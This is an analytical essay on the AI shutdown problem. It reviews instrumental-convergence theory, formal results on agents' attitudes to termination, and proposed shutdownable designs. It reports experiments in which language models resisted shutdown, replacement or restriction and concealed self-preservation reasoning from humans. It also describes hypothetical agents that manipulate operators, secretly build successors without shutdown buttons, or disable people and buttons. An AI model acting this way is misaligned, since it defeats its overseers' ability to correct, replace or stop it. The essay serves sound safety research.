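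Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If they reply that a sensible agent would care little about which sheep it was counting, they give up the idea that each state counts equally. The second option is more plausible, but it requires someone to decide, on grounds outside the mathematics, which differences between states a goal could reasonably be about.

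We face a similar choice about whether to count different states of the world after shutdown as different outcomes. Suppose we do, and the robot can arrange the warehouse in nine ways and then stay on or shut down. There are 18 end states, and the robot is off in half of them. If we draw the reward for each end state from the same distribution, the robot's best plan ends in shutdown half the time. But only one of the 18 end states comes from shutting down at once and leaving the warehouse as it is, so nearly every goal still gives the robot a reason to avoid immediate shutdown. The count therefore supports a tendency to avoid termination before the work is done much better than a tendency to avoid termination altogether.

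The pattern can disappear if the agent cares about whole histories. Suppose a program makes three choices between 0 and 1. If it begins with 1, a screen displays its other two choices, and if it begins with 0, the screen stays blank. The screen has one possible history after 0 and four after 1. If the program cares only about what appears on the screen, and we draw the values of all five histories in the same way, the blank screen is best with probability 1/5. With 20 further choices instead of two, the probability falls to about one in a million.

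If the program's goal also depends on the choices themselves, four histories begin with 0 and four begin with 1, so going blank is now best half the time. A defender could reply that a program that is really off makes no more choices, which restores the count of one against four. That is fair for this example, but it shows how much depends on what the modeller decides to count. At the extreme, a goal of the kind Bales described, which is satisfied by only one exact way of behaving, can favour any behaviour.

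More ordinary goals can also concern how something comes about. A second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), gives the example of an agent that respects human preferences. It may prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to stop once someone has. These preferences are consistent because a history with an ignored request is different from one with no request.

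### Possible goals and trained goals

Turner and colleagues say that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. Turner (2022), in a dissertation that develops the theory, nevertheless concludes that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That would follow only if training picked goals roughly at random.

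For the robot with nine rooms, 90% of the arrangements favour a room, regardless of which goals training tends to produce. But if training were 50 times as likely to produce a goal that ranks shutdown first as one that ranks any particular room first, about 85% of trained robots (50 out of 59) would favour shutdown. With the opposite bias, fewer than 1% would.

Thorstad makes the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but this does not show that he could easily have held them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of arrangements in which a crime comes first, but it would not make him more likely to commit one.

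Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the theory. In Thorstad's account, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave well in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move among states it never encountered in training. Training places no limits on the rewards of those states, so the swapping argument applies to them, and the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it cares enough about the future.

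Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one, because it has learned something general about theft. It could likewise learn something general about requests to shut down.

Trained systems sometimes generalise badly. Thorstad describes a program that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such failures mostly involve very simple systems with narrow training. Either way, whether a system will respond well to an unfamiliar shutdown request depends on how training works, so it can't be settled by counting reward functions.

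None of this makes resistance to shutdown unlikely. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He presents instrumental convergence as a tendency to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and leaves open how closely the goals of real systems will resemble random ones.

### One goal among several

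Thorstad argues that we can't predict what an agent with several goals will do from an argument about just one of them. We would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them against one another. Suppose a program would gain 10 units of utility from the chess games it would win by staying on, but lose 30 by ignoring its operators' request to stop. Its interest in chess gives it a reason to avoid termination, but stopping would leave it with 20 more units of utility overall.

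A coherent agent has a single utility function, which already combines everything it cares about. The claim that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid termination could therefore mean that most utility functions rank staying on above stopping, or that most of the separate things an agent might care about would go better if it stayed on. Evidence for the second version is easier to find, but we can infer which option an agent prefers only from the first. Turner and colleagues count whole reward functions, so in their model Thorstad's demand becomes a question about which reward functions are likely.

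Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because nobody would be able to turn it off. That argument depends on agents avoiding shutdown even when continuing to run would be catastrophic, but a catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the goals an agent might have. Anyone who uses the majority claim to support the argument therefore has to show that the agent cares little about people, or that it cares about something else enough to outweigh the disaster.

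### Models that carried on after a shutdown notice

Researchers have also tested whether trained AI models avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. All three are now outdated.

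This looks like instrumental convergence, since the models had a task and shutdown would have stopped them from finishing it. But the rates fell sharply when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | not reported by Thorstad | not reported by Thorstad | 67% |
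| Put shutdown above any other instruction | not reported by Thorstad | not reported by Thorstad | 2% |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, followed up with clearer instructions in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

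That last result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, because the explanation made the threat to the models' existence more explicit. It is easier to explain if the models were trying to do what the user wanted and had misjudged whether the task or the shutdown mattered more. Grok 4's behaviour under the milder instructions is still concerning, but Thorstad notes that most of the results for the other 12 models could be evidence against widespread resistance. He adds that the models were tested on only one kind of task and that continuing with it would have harmed nobody.

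### The SURVAIVAL study

A larger and more recent study, *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested clearer conflicts by placing 15 models from six developers in 142 simulated situations. In each one, a simulated human left the model to make a decision that affected the model itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement or give up access to something. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the model's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, without assuming anything about motives.

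Models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the human did not get the outcome they needed. The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Such large differences between models from the same developer suggest that training and design matter a great deal, which would be surprising if avoiding termination followed from having almost any goal.

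The overall rate does not estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the situations to encourage self-preservation. They also counted mild cases in which a model protested and then complied. Because the human had already delegated the decision, they counted a model that handed it back as well. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of its cases, though they acknowledge that deferring to a human can be reasonable.

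Models most often justified self-preservation by citing what would happen to them, in 37% of cases. They cited the task in another 30% and the interests of other people in 19%. The cases that cited the task best fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, since the model presented its continued operation as a means to something else. A model that cites its own fate may value survival for its own sake, or may be repeating what people usually say about death.

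Zhang and colleagues tested these reasons by changing one feature of a situation at a time. In 12 situations, they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode. The share of runs in which the model preserved itself and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When they instead ensured the work would get done without the model, the share in which it cited the task fell to about 6%, and the share in which it cited its own fate did not change. So the two kinds of reason seem to correspond to real differences in behaviour.

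They also compared pairs of situations that differed mainly in who or what would suffer:

| Situation | Rate of self-preservation |
|---|---|
| A test result will decide whether the model is replaced and deleted | 24% |
| The same test result will change nothing | 5% |
| A model must delete its memory, which holds a free clinic's only copy of some notes | 54% |
| A model must delete its memory, which holds no such notes | 10% |
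| A cost cut will remove the model | 51% |
| A cost cut will remove an ordinary software tool | 64% |

Comparing the test results suggests that some models act to protect themselves. But the clinic's notes had a larger effect, and the models that kept the notes were protecting someone else's property. The last two rates did not differ significantly, but they show that a model may resist a cut even when its own future is not at stake. Someone who saw only the case where the cut removed the model could easily take this resistance for a survival instinct.

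The rates for different kinds of decision also bear on the distinction between ruin and termination. Models showed self-preservation most often, in 69% of runs, when deciding whether to give up access or computing power. Decisions about whether to accept shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine kinds. If these results are typical, models may resist losing resources more than being shut down.

The reasons a model gives may differ from its real ones. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhang and colleagues could compare the replies with the written reasoning preceding them. In 35 of its 79 cases of self-preservation, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the replies disclosed this to the human in only 17 of those 35. Even the written reasoning may not reveal what caused the behaviour.

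Models might also be reacting to an obvious test. In an earlier experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 took a harmful action in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker effect. Telling models they were being evaluated lowered the self-preservation rate from 68% to 60%, and two models that nearly always identified the situation as a test still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs.

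### Why the experiments say little about coherent optimisers

These results are weak evidence for the majority claim, partly because 15 models are not a random sample of possible goals. Six developers trained them on similar human writing, which is full of characters who fear death, and a model can imitate such a character without calculating that survival would serve a goal. Zhang and colleagues note that a system that only plays this role can still do harm when it has tools.

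It is also unclear whether the models have stable preferences of the kind the axioms describe. If a model behaves differently when its instructions change, that does not prove it lacks such preferences, since a coherent agent that wants to obey will respond to clearer orders. But the same behaviour could come from obedience, imitation, confusion or a wish to survive, and these imply very different values of *R*.

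The low rates are equally weak evidence against the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid termination. If training made Gemini 4 Argon willing to stop, that shows developers can produce such a system, but not how many of the goals they might have given it would have had the same effect.

To test whether a model avoids termination as a coherent optimiser would, researchers could offer it gambles that vary the chance of shutdown and the benefit to its task, and find the chance of shutdown at which it switches from accepting to refusing. A coherent agent's switching points would fit a single set of utilities and would stay the same when the researchers reworded the gambles without changing their content. If the model assigned shutdown a lower utility than continued operation even when another system was certain to complete the task equally well, that would be evidence that it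 valued its own survival for more than its usefulness to the task.

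## Goals for which termination is neutral or welcome

According to the all-else-equal claim, every agent with a goal has some reason to avoid termination. A single goal that termination serves at least as well as continued operation would refute this claim. Such goals are easy to write down, though they may be rare among the goals of real systems.

### The sign of the reward

Suppose a program receives a reward of *r* in every period it operates and has a discount factor of *d*. Running for ever is worth *r*/(1 − *d*), so the program should continue only if this exceeds the value of stopping. If *d* is 0.99 and *r* is 2, running for ever is worth 200, so the program should continue if stopping is worth 150 but stop if stopping is worth 250. If stopping is worth 0, only the sign of *r* matters. For example, if *r* is −2, running for ever is worth −200, so the program should stop immediately.

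A designer can therefore make a program prefer to stop by subtracting the same number from every reward. This does nothing in a task of fixed length. If a delivery robot must work for exactly five periods, subtracting 4 from every reward takes 20 from the total of every plan and leaves their order unchanged. But suppose the robot can choose when to finish, and ignore discounting for simplicity:

| Plan | Periods | Total reward | After subtracting 2 per period | After subtracting 4 per period |
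|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round | 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Short round | 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's best plan changes from the full round to the short round, and then to stopping at once.

This is consistent with the rule that utility has no natural zero, which concerns adding the same number to the total for every trajectory. Subtracting 4 from every reward takes 20 from the full round, 8 from the short round and nothing from stopping, so it produces a different utility function. To leave choices unchanged, the designer would also have to subtract 4 in every period after shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, that would take 40 from every plan.

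### Death in universal artificial intelligence

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the agent will perceive next. Some stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so AIXI's probabilities for its next perception can add up to less than 1.

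Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it neither perceives nor acts. They prove that a reward-maximising agent will act exactly as if death were an absorbing state where the reward is always 0, even if the agent has no concept of death.

The paper's main results concern a version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

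An agent with positive rewards may still risk death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. One safely gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the chance of death were below 1/3, it would choose the risky action every time. If we keep the original even chance of death but subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky action.

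Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to death. They suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what happens next, and examine an agent that assumes the worst. In their example, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every later period. Taking the risk is then worth 4/3, which is more than playing safe is worth. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers both values by 3, so it no longer affects the choice. Whether the agent appears to seek or avoid death therefore depends on how the modeller interprets the missing probability.

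An agent that must learn about its environment may also underestimate the danger. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI grows more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a risk, since it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% credence that its world is safe and a 50% credence that each period carries a 10% chance of death. After surviving 20 periods, it puts the chance that its world is dangerous at about 11%, even if the world really is dangerous. So an agent may take increasing risks with its survival even though it values it.

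### Finished goals and deadlines

In a debate quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Stuart Russell describes a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, its best policy includes pressing the button. Russell is right as long as pressing it does not interfere with fetching the coffee. But if the robot's utility is 1 once it has delivered the coffee and 0 otherwise, it has no reason to stay on after delivery.

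In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) explain why an agent might keep acting after achieving its goal. Suppose it wants at least a thousand paperclips to exist, has made a million, and is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. It can still raise that probability slightly by making more paperclips or gathering more evidence. If it never assigns zero probability to failure, it will always have a reason to continue. Goldstein and Robinson call this "entrenchment" and warn that it could eventually lead the agent to compete with people for resources.

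Doubt gives the agent only a very weak reason to continue, since staying on can raise its expected utility by at most 0.00001. If the agent also cared slightly about saving electricity, and valued the electricity needed for another check at 0.0001, it would stop. It would also stop if checking carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the paperclips. Entrenchment is therefore a danger mainly when the agent cares about nothing else. It also requires that the agent can still affect the outcome, since otherwise being unsure whether it succeeded gives it no reason to stay on.

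An agent whose goal has a deadline can become indifferent to termination once the deadline passes. A program whose only goal is to file a tax return by midnight has a reason to stay on at eleven o'clock if it has not yet filed. After midnight it has either met the deadline or missed it, and nothing it does can change that. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with deadlines may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, but they point out that an agent may be unsure what time it is. A program that assigns a 1% chance to its clock being fast has a reason to try filing again.

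### Successors and sacrifices

Suppose a program that manages a city's water can keep 95% of homes supplied, and its replacement would supply 99%. If the program's only goal is to supply as many homes as possible, it should welcome the replacement, even though the operators will delete the old program.

A defender of the all-else-equal claim might object that all else is not equal, because deletion brings in a better program. But if we hold the water supply fixed, this program is indifferent between running and not running. If we hold only the replacement fixed, the old program has a reason to keep running if it could help supply a few more homes, and a reason to stop if it could only get in the way.

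The program should accept deletion only if its successor is likely enough to share its goal. If a successor with a different goal would supply only 50% of homes, the chance of getting such a successor must be below 4/49, or about 8%. An agent that expects its replacement to have a different goal has the usual reason to resist termination.

An agent may accept its own termination without accepting the end of its project. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay that proposes agents with incomplete preferences, imagines a paperclip-making agent that secretly builds a successor with no shutdown button. Its operators could then switch off the original without stopping paperclip production.

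Some goals require the agent's destruction. Suppose a space probe's only goal is to deflect a particular asteroid, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding if it crashes into the asteroid and no chance otherwise. If the probe could instead deflect the asteroid and survive, it would be indifferent between deflecting it that way and deflecting it by crashing.

The example fits the all-else-equal claim better if the probe wants to protect people from every asteroid. Suppose this one would kill ten million people, and a surviving probe could expect to save one million others later. Crashing saves nine million more people in expectation, so the probe should crash, but the million later lives still give it a reason to survive. An agent can therefore be willing to sacrifice itself even if the claim is true. The probe with the narrower goal is a counterexample because it has nothing left to do once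 this asteroid is stopped.

### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make such a system useful, its designers would prevent it from shutting down until it had completed tasks for people. They might, for example, lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe in return for work. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so its goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Martin and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar use for agents with negative rewards, but warned that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk.

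Goldstein and Robinson argue that a system whose goal is to shut down would be less prone to entrenchment. It cannot keep checking whether it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it knows it has not yet shut down.

Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that agents that want to be shut down would manipulate people into shutting them down. People often shut a system down because it is misbehaving, which gives such an agent a reason to misbehave. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 1, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. If it would be shut down after finishing 100 hours of assigned work, doing the work is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it could alarm its operators into shutting it down after one hour, that would be worth 0.99. An agent that did not discount would have no reason to hurry, but it would still misbehave if this made shutdown more likely.

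Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from such failures. If a system meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can restart it with different incentives. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", which reduces a misbehaving system's computing power until it is barely running, without switching it off. If this delayed shutdown by 200 hours, misbehaving would be worth only about 0.13, and the agent would do better to work. But the plan assumes that the operators can safely keep the system in that state. If its threats are serious enough, they may have to switch it off immediately, which would achieve its goal.

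Even an agent that wants to stop may first seek power or resources. Goldstein and Robinson consider one that fears it would get no second chance if an attempt to shut itself down failed, and so disables anyone who might interfere. They reply that people would be more likely to block a takeover than an attempt at shutdown. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences for the time it was off. One that regarded all its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all, greatly harming everyone else.

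A shutdown-seeking agent might also build other agents to help it. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these helpers safe, because it would face the same problems as human designers. This is doubtful, because the agent needs its helpers not to obstruct its shutdown but has no reason to care what they do afterwards.

### Agents that seek variety

Some agents have no reward for survival but appear to value it anyway. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, describe an agent that maximises the variety of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow. They measure variety by entropy, which is ln *n* for an even spread over *n* possibilities and zero when there is only one. In each period the agent scores

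*a* × (entropy of its actions) + *b* × (entropy of the next state),

where *a* and *b* are weights, and it maximises the expected discounted sum.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can always choose freely among five actions values its future at ln 5/0.01, or about 161. Death is worth zero because a dead agent can only stay dead. In one simulation, a mouse with this goal led a cat around an obstacle and then ate the food the cat had left unguarded. The mouse took a greater risk of being caught when it was close to starving.

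Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that such agents avoid death only because the modeller has assigned death zero entropy. Physically, death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which increases entropy, so it should attract an agent that seeks variety. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, a living agent's five actions have predictable results, and a dead agent's remains drift at random among 1,000 equally likely states. Life is still worth about 161, but death is worth ln 1,000/0.01, or about 691.

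Kiefer's objection is weaker when *b* is zero, the default in the experiments. The disorder of the remains then does not affect the score, and a dead agent scores zero because it has no choices. Kiefer would answer that dividing the world into the agent's actions and everything else already gives the agent a sense of self to preserve.

A small change to the measure of action variety can also make death neutral. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider scoring the variety of an agent's actions relative to an even spread over the actions available to it. An agent with five available actions can then score at most ln 5 − ln 5 = 0 in each period, and a dead agent, which has only one, scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. If state variety doesn't count, the agent has no reason to avoid death.

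Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found that the behaviour of another kind of agent also depended on how they modelled death. This agent minimised a quantity that was lower when it reached preferred states and made informative observations. It lived on a small grid with two unreliable food sources and died if its energy ran out. When the penalty for death was zero, the agent ranked near-starvation above being well fed, unless its choices were almost free of randomness. At a penalty of 100, it both survived and explored. At 1,382, the value implied by its stated preference against death, it lived much longer but stayed in a small part of the grid.

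### When the steps towards shutdown become the goal

An agent trained to shut down may learn to stay on. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a reward function rewards progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. In their three-state example, an agent waits in a common state, with a reward of 0, until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state, with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the common state.

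Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance to leave the common state comes once in 100 periods on average. An agent that always moves on earns 99 every 102 periods, or about 0.97 per period. Suppose the designers then mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5. Under this mistaken reward, staying there earns 5 per period, while moving on earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and, under the true reward, loses 1 per period, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly conflating means and ends produces this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance to return to it is rare enough.

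Such mistakes can arise when a program learns its rewards from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of a video game may prefer the one in which the player is closer to winning, and the program may then learn to reward being close to winning for its own sake. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained this way climbed to the top of a ladder on the route to a key and stayed there.

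Marklund and colleagues apply the idea informally to shutdown, which their theorem does not cover. People who want an agent to shut down may reward it for steps towards shutdown, and it may then stay on to keep collecting those rewards. Suppose shutting down gives a single reward of 100 and waiting beside the switch gives 2 per period. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 200, so the agent never presses the switch. At 0.9, waiting forever is worth only 20, so it shuts down immediately.

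Goldstein and Robinson describe a similar failure, in which an agent learns to value pressing the button and disconnects it so that it can keep pressing. One possible remedy they mention is the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. In the switch example, subtracting 3 from every reward would make waiting forever worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.99, while shutdown would still be worth 97. The agent would then press the switch, but it would also give up more of its useful work. The original reward from a permanent job would have to be almost 4 per period, instead of just over 1, for the agent to prefer the job to shutting down.

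## Agent designs that would not pay to stay in operation

An agent that wants to shut down may misbehave to make that happen, so a safer design might be an agent that does useful work and does not mind when the work ends. Such an agent is surprisingly hard to specify, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems that explain why. Designers can try to avoid the problem by dropping some of the theorems' assumptions.

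### Thornley's theorem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a press at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Its action changes only these chances, and not what would happen after a press or without one. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

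- Option set independence: its preference between two gambles does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward induction: it predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it does not care whether it tried to interfere with the button, if everything else is the same.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: it does not care if probability moves between prospects that it likes equally.
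- Transitivity: the same condition as in the axioms of coherence.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Since the agent does not mind interfering, it sees each of the three actions as a gamble between the same two outcomes, staying on and shutdown, and only the odds differ. If it prefers staying on, it prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% chance, so it tries to prevent the button press. If it prefers shutdown, it tries to cause the button press.

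This theorem assumes a preference about the button, so it cannot show that most agents have one. A second theorem partly addresses this by adding the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If a short run and a long run can each yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 possible pairs of one short and one long run, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between two facts in a short run and one in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a short run to one in a long run. Indifference about shutdown is therefore possible, but any small change in the results can turn it into a preference.

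A third theorem connects this to patience. Suppose the agent would give up 50 facts in the first period to discover 101 in the second, and does not mind an idle period before shutdown. It would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

### Being asked to stop

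Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the food it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the food and a conditional preference for dropping it when asked.

A shutdown request can reverse an agent's preference about shutdown by changing its beliefs. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to a program normally and −990 if doing so causes a disaster, while stopping is worth 0. If the program puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, staying on has an expected value of 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises that chance to 5%, the expected value falls to −40, and the program should stop. Because its preference has reversed, the program can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions.

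The program may also care about the request itself, as an agent that respects human preferences would. It would then violate the third condition, because it would prefer not to have interfered with the button after a request.

Both replies require the agent to care about something people care about. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that treating human requests as evidence works only if the agent's goal is to maximise its user's utility, and giving it that goal is already most of what designers want to achieve. Thorstad thinks much less would do. He writes that his dog does not always obey him, "but he will not eat me", and thinks an agent likewise only has to care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

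Thorstad is right that the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. But Thornley wants a safeguard in case training goes wrong and the agent cares very little about people, and the fact that a better-behaved agent would listen does not help in that case.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed utility indifference, which adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutdown always has the same expected utility as staying on. If the program that manages a city's water assigns an expected utility of 100 to staying on and 30 to shutdown, the correcting term adds 70 to shutdown. The correction depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved, so the agent violates option set independence.

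Full compensation makes the agent behave as if shutdown could not happen. Suppose a project costs 10 now and returns 12 next week, but there is a 99% chance of shutdown before then. The project returns only 0.12 on average, yet the agent goes ahead because the compensation would replace the lost return. The agent also has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that Armstrong specified a utility function but no method for training an agent to have it.

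### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead. His agents have preferences only between trajectories that last the same time before shutdown. An agent that makes paperclips would always choose five paperclips over four if both runs were long or both were short, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but always choose mint chocolate chip over mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavours with different utilities.

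A big enough change to one of the ice creams would give Thornley a preference. He would choose pistachio, for example, if someone put raisins in the mint. His proposed agent would keep choosing at random however many paperclips were added to one of the runs. The break-even formula does not apply to such an agent, because the formula compares *V* with *R*, and the agent has no common scale for a run that continues and a run that ends.

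An agent can choose at random between short and long runs without resisting shutdown about half the time, if Thornley is right that a competent agent will not choose at random between gambles that give every run length some probability. Outside training, an agent always faces such gambles, because it can never be sure how long a run will last. It might resist shutdown and fail, or cooperate and find that nobody presses the button.

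### How Neutrality+ follows

Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get. If you have no preference between the flavours, you will not pay the assistant a dollar to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects competent agents to follow the same principle. Since his agents have no preference between runs of different lengths, they will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another. He calls this condition Neutrality.

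Suppose an agent must choose between two options:

| Option | Utility of a short run | Utility of a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| B: pay 1 to resist shutdown | 3 | 9 | 95% |

An ordinary maximiser values A at 7 and B at 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.7, so it takes B and resists. It would still resist if resisting lowered the payoff of a run by anything up to 2.7. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. A is better by 1 whether the run is short or long, so the agent takes A. If it treats short and long runs as equally likely under both options, A is worth 7 and B is worth 6. Any other fixed odds would also favour A.

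The result holds only if resisting shutdown makes the agent achieve less of its goal, however long the run turns out to be. Thornley argues that it nearly always will, because the agent could have spent the same time, energy and computing power on its goal.

Neutrality does not determine every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest the money and earn $3 later if nobody shuts it down first. Taking the money is better by $1 in a short run, and investing is better by $2 in a long run. To compare these amounts, designers have to set an exchange rate between gains in short runs and gains in long runs. Thornley suggests setting it by training the agent to be indifferent between certain even gambles, such as one that gives an extra dollar only in a short run and one that gives it only in a long run.

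With equal weights, the argument for investing has three steps. Investing yields 0 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so the agent prefers it, by Neutrality, to an even gamble between 0 in a short run and 2.8 in a long one. The agent is indifferent between that gamble and one that yields 1.4 at either length, by the exchange rate. It prefers 1.4 at either length to taking the money, which yields 1 at either length, again by Neutrality. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the money, so it invests.

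In general, the agent takes a weighted sum of the utility each option would give at each length and chooses the option with the highest total. Thornley calls this Neutrality+, and his proof also uses a weak form of independence. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes, even though it may know that it can. Designers can set the weights to make the agent act as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely, which avoids the bad investments that utility indifference encourages.

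### Whether incomplete preferences invite money pumps

Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a long run that earns $10. A trader offers to swap it for a short run that earns $10, and then to swap that for a long run that earns $9. The agent has no preference about either swap, so it may accept both and end up with a long run that earns $1 less than the one it started with. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that capable agents would notice such dangers and complete their preferences to avoid them.

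Thornley disputed this in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that agents can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility. An agent can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would refuse the $9 run after giving up the $10 one. Bales has also questioned whether the threat of exploitation would turn AI systems into expected-utility maximisers.

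Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for an agent's preferences to depend on the past. This is the same disagreement about resolute choice that arose over growth-maximisers. Thornley answers that engineers do not need to settle the disagreement, because they only need to build an agent that can make a plan and stick to it.

That is a good answer for an engineer, but it requires accepting that the agent is not coherent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The design therefore does not refute a claim about coherent agents, though it casts doubt on the further assumption that every capable agent will be coherent.

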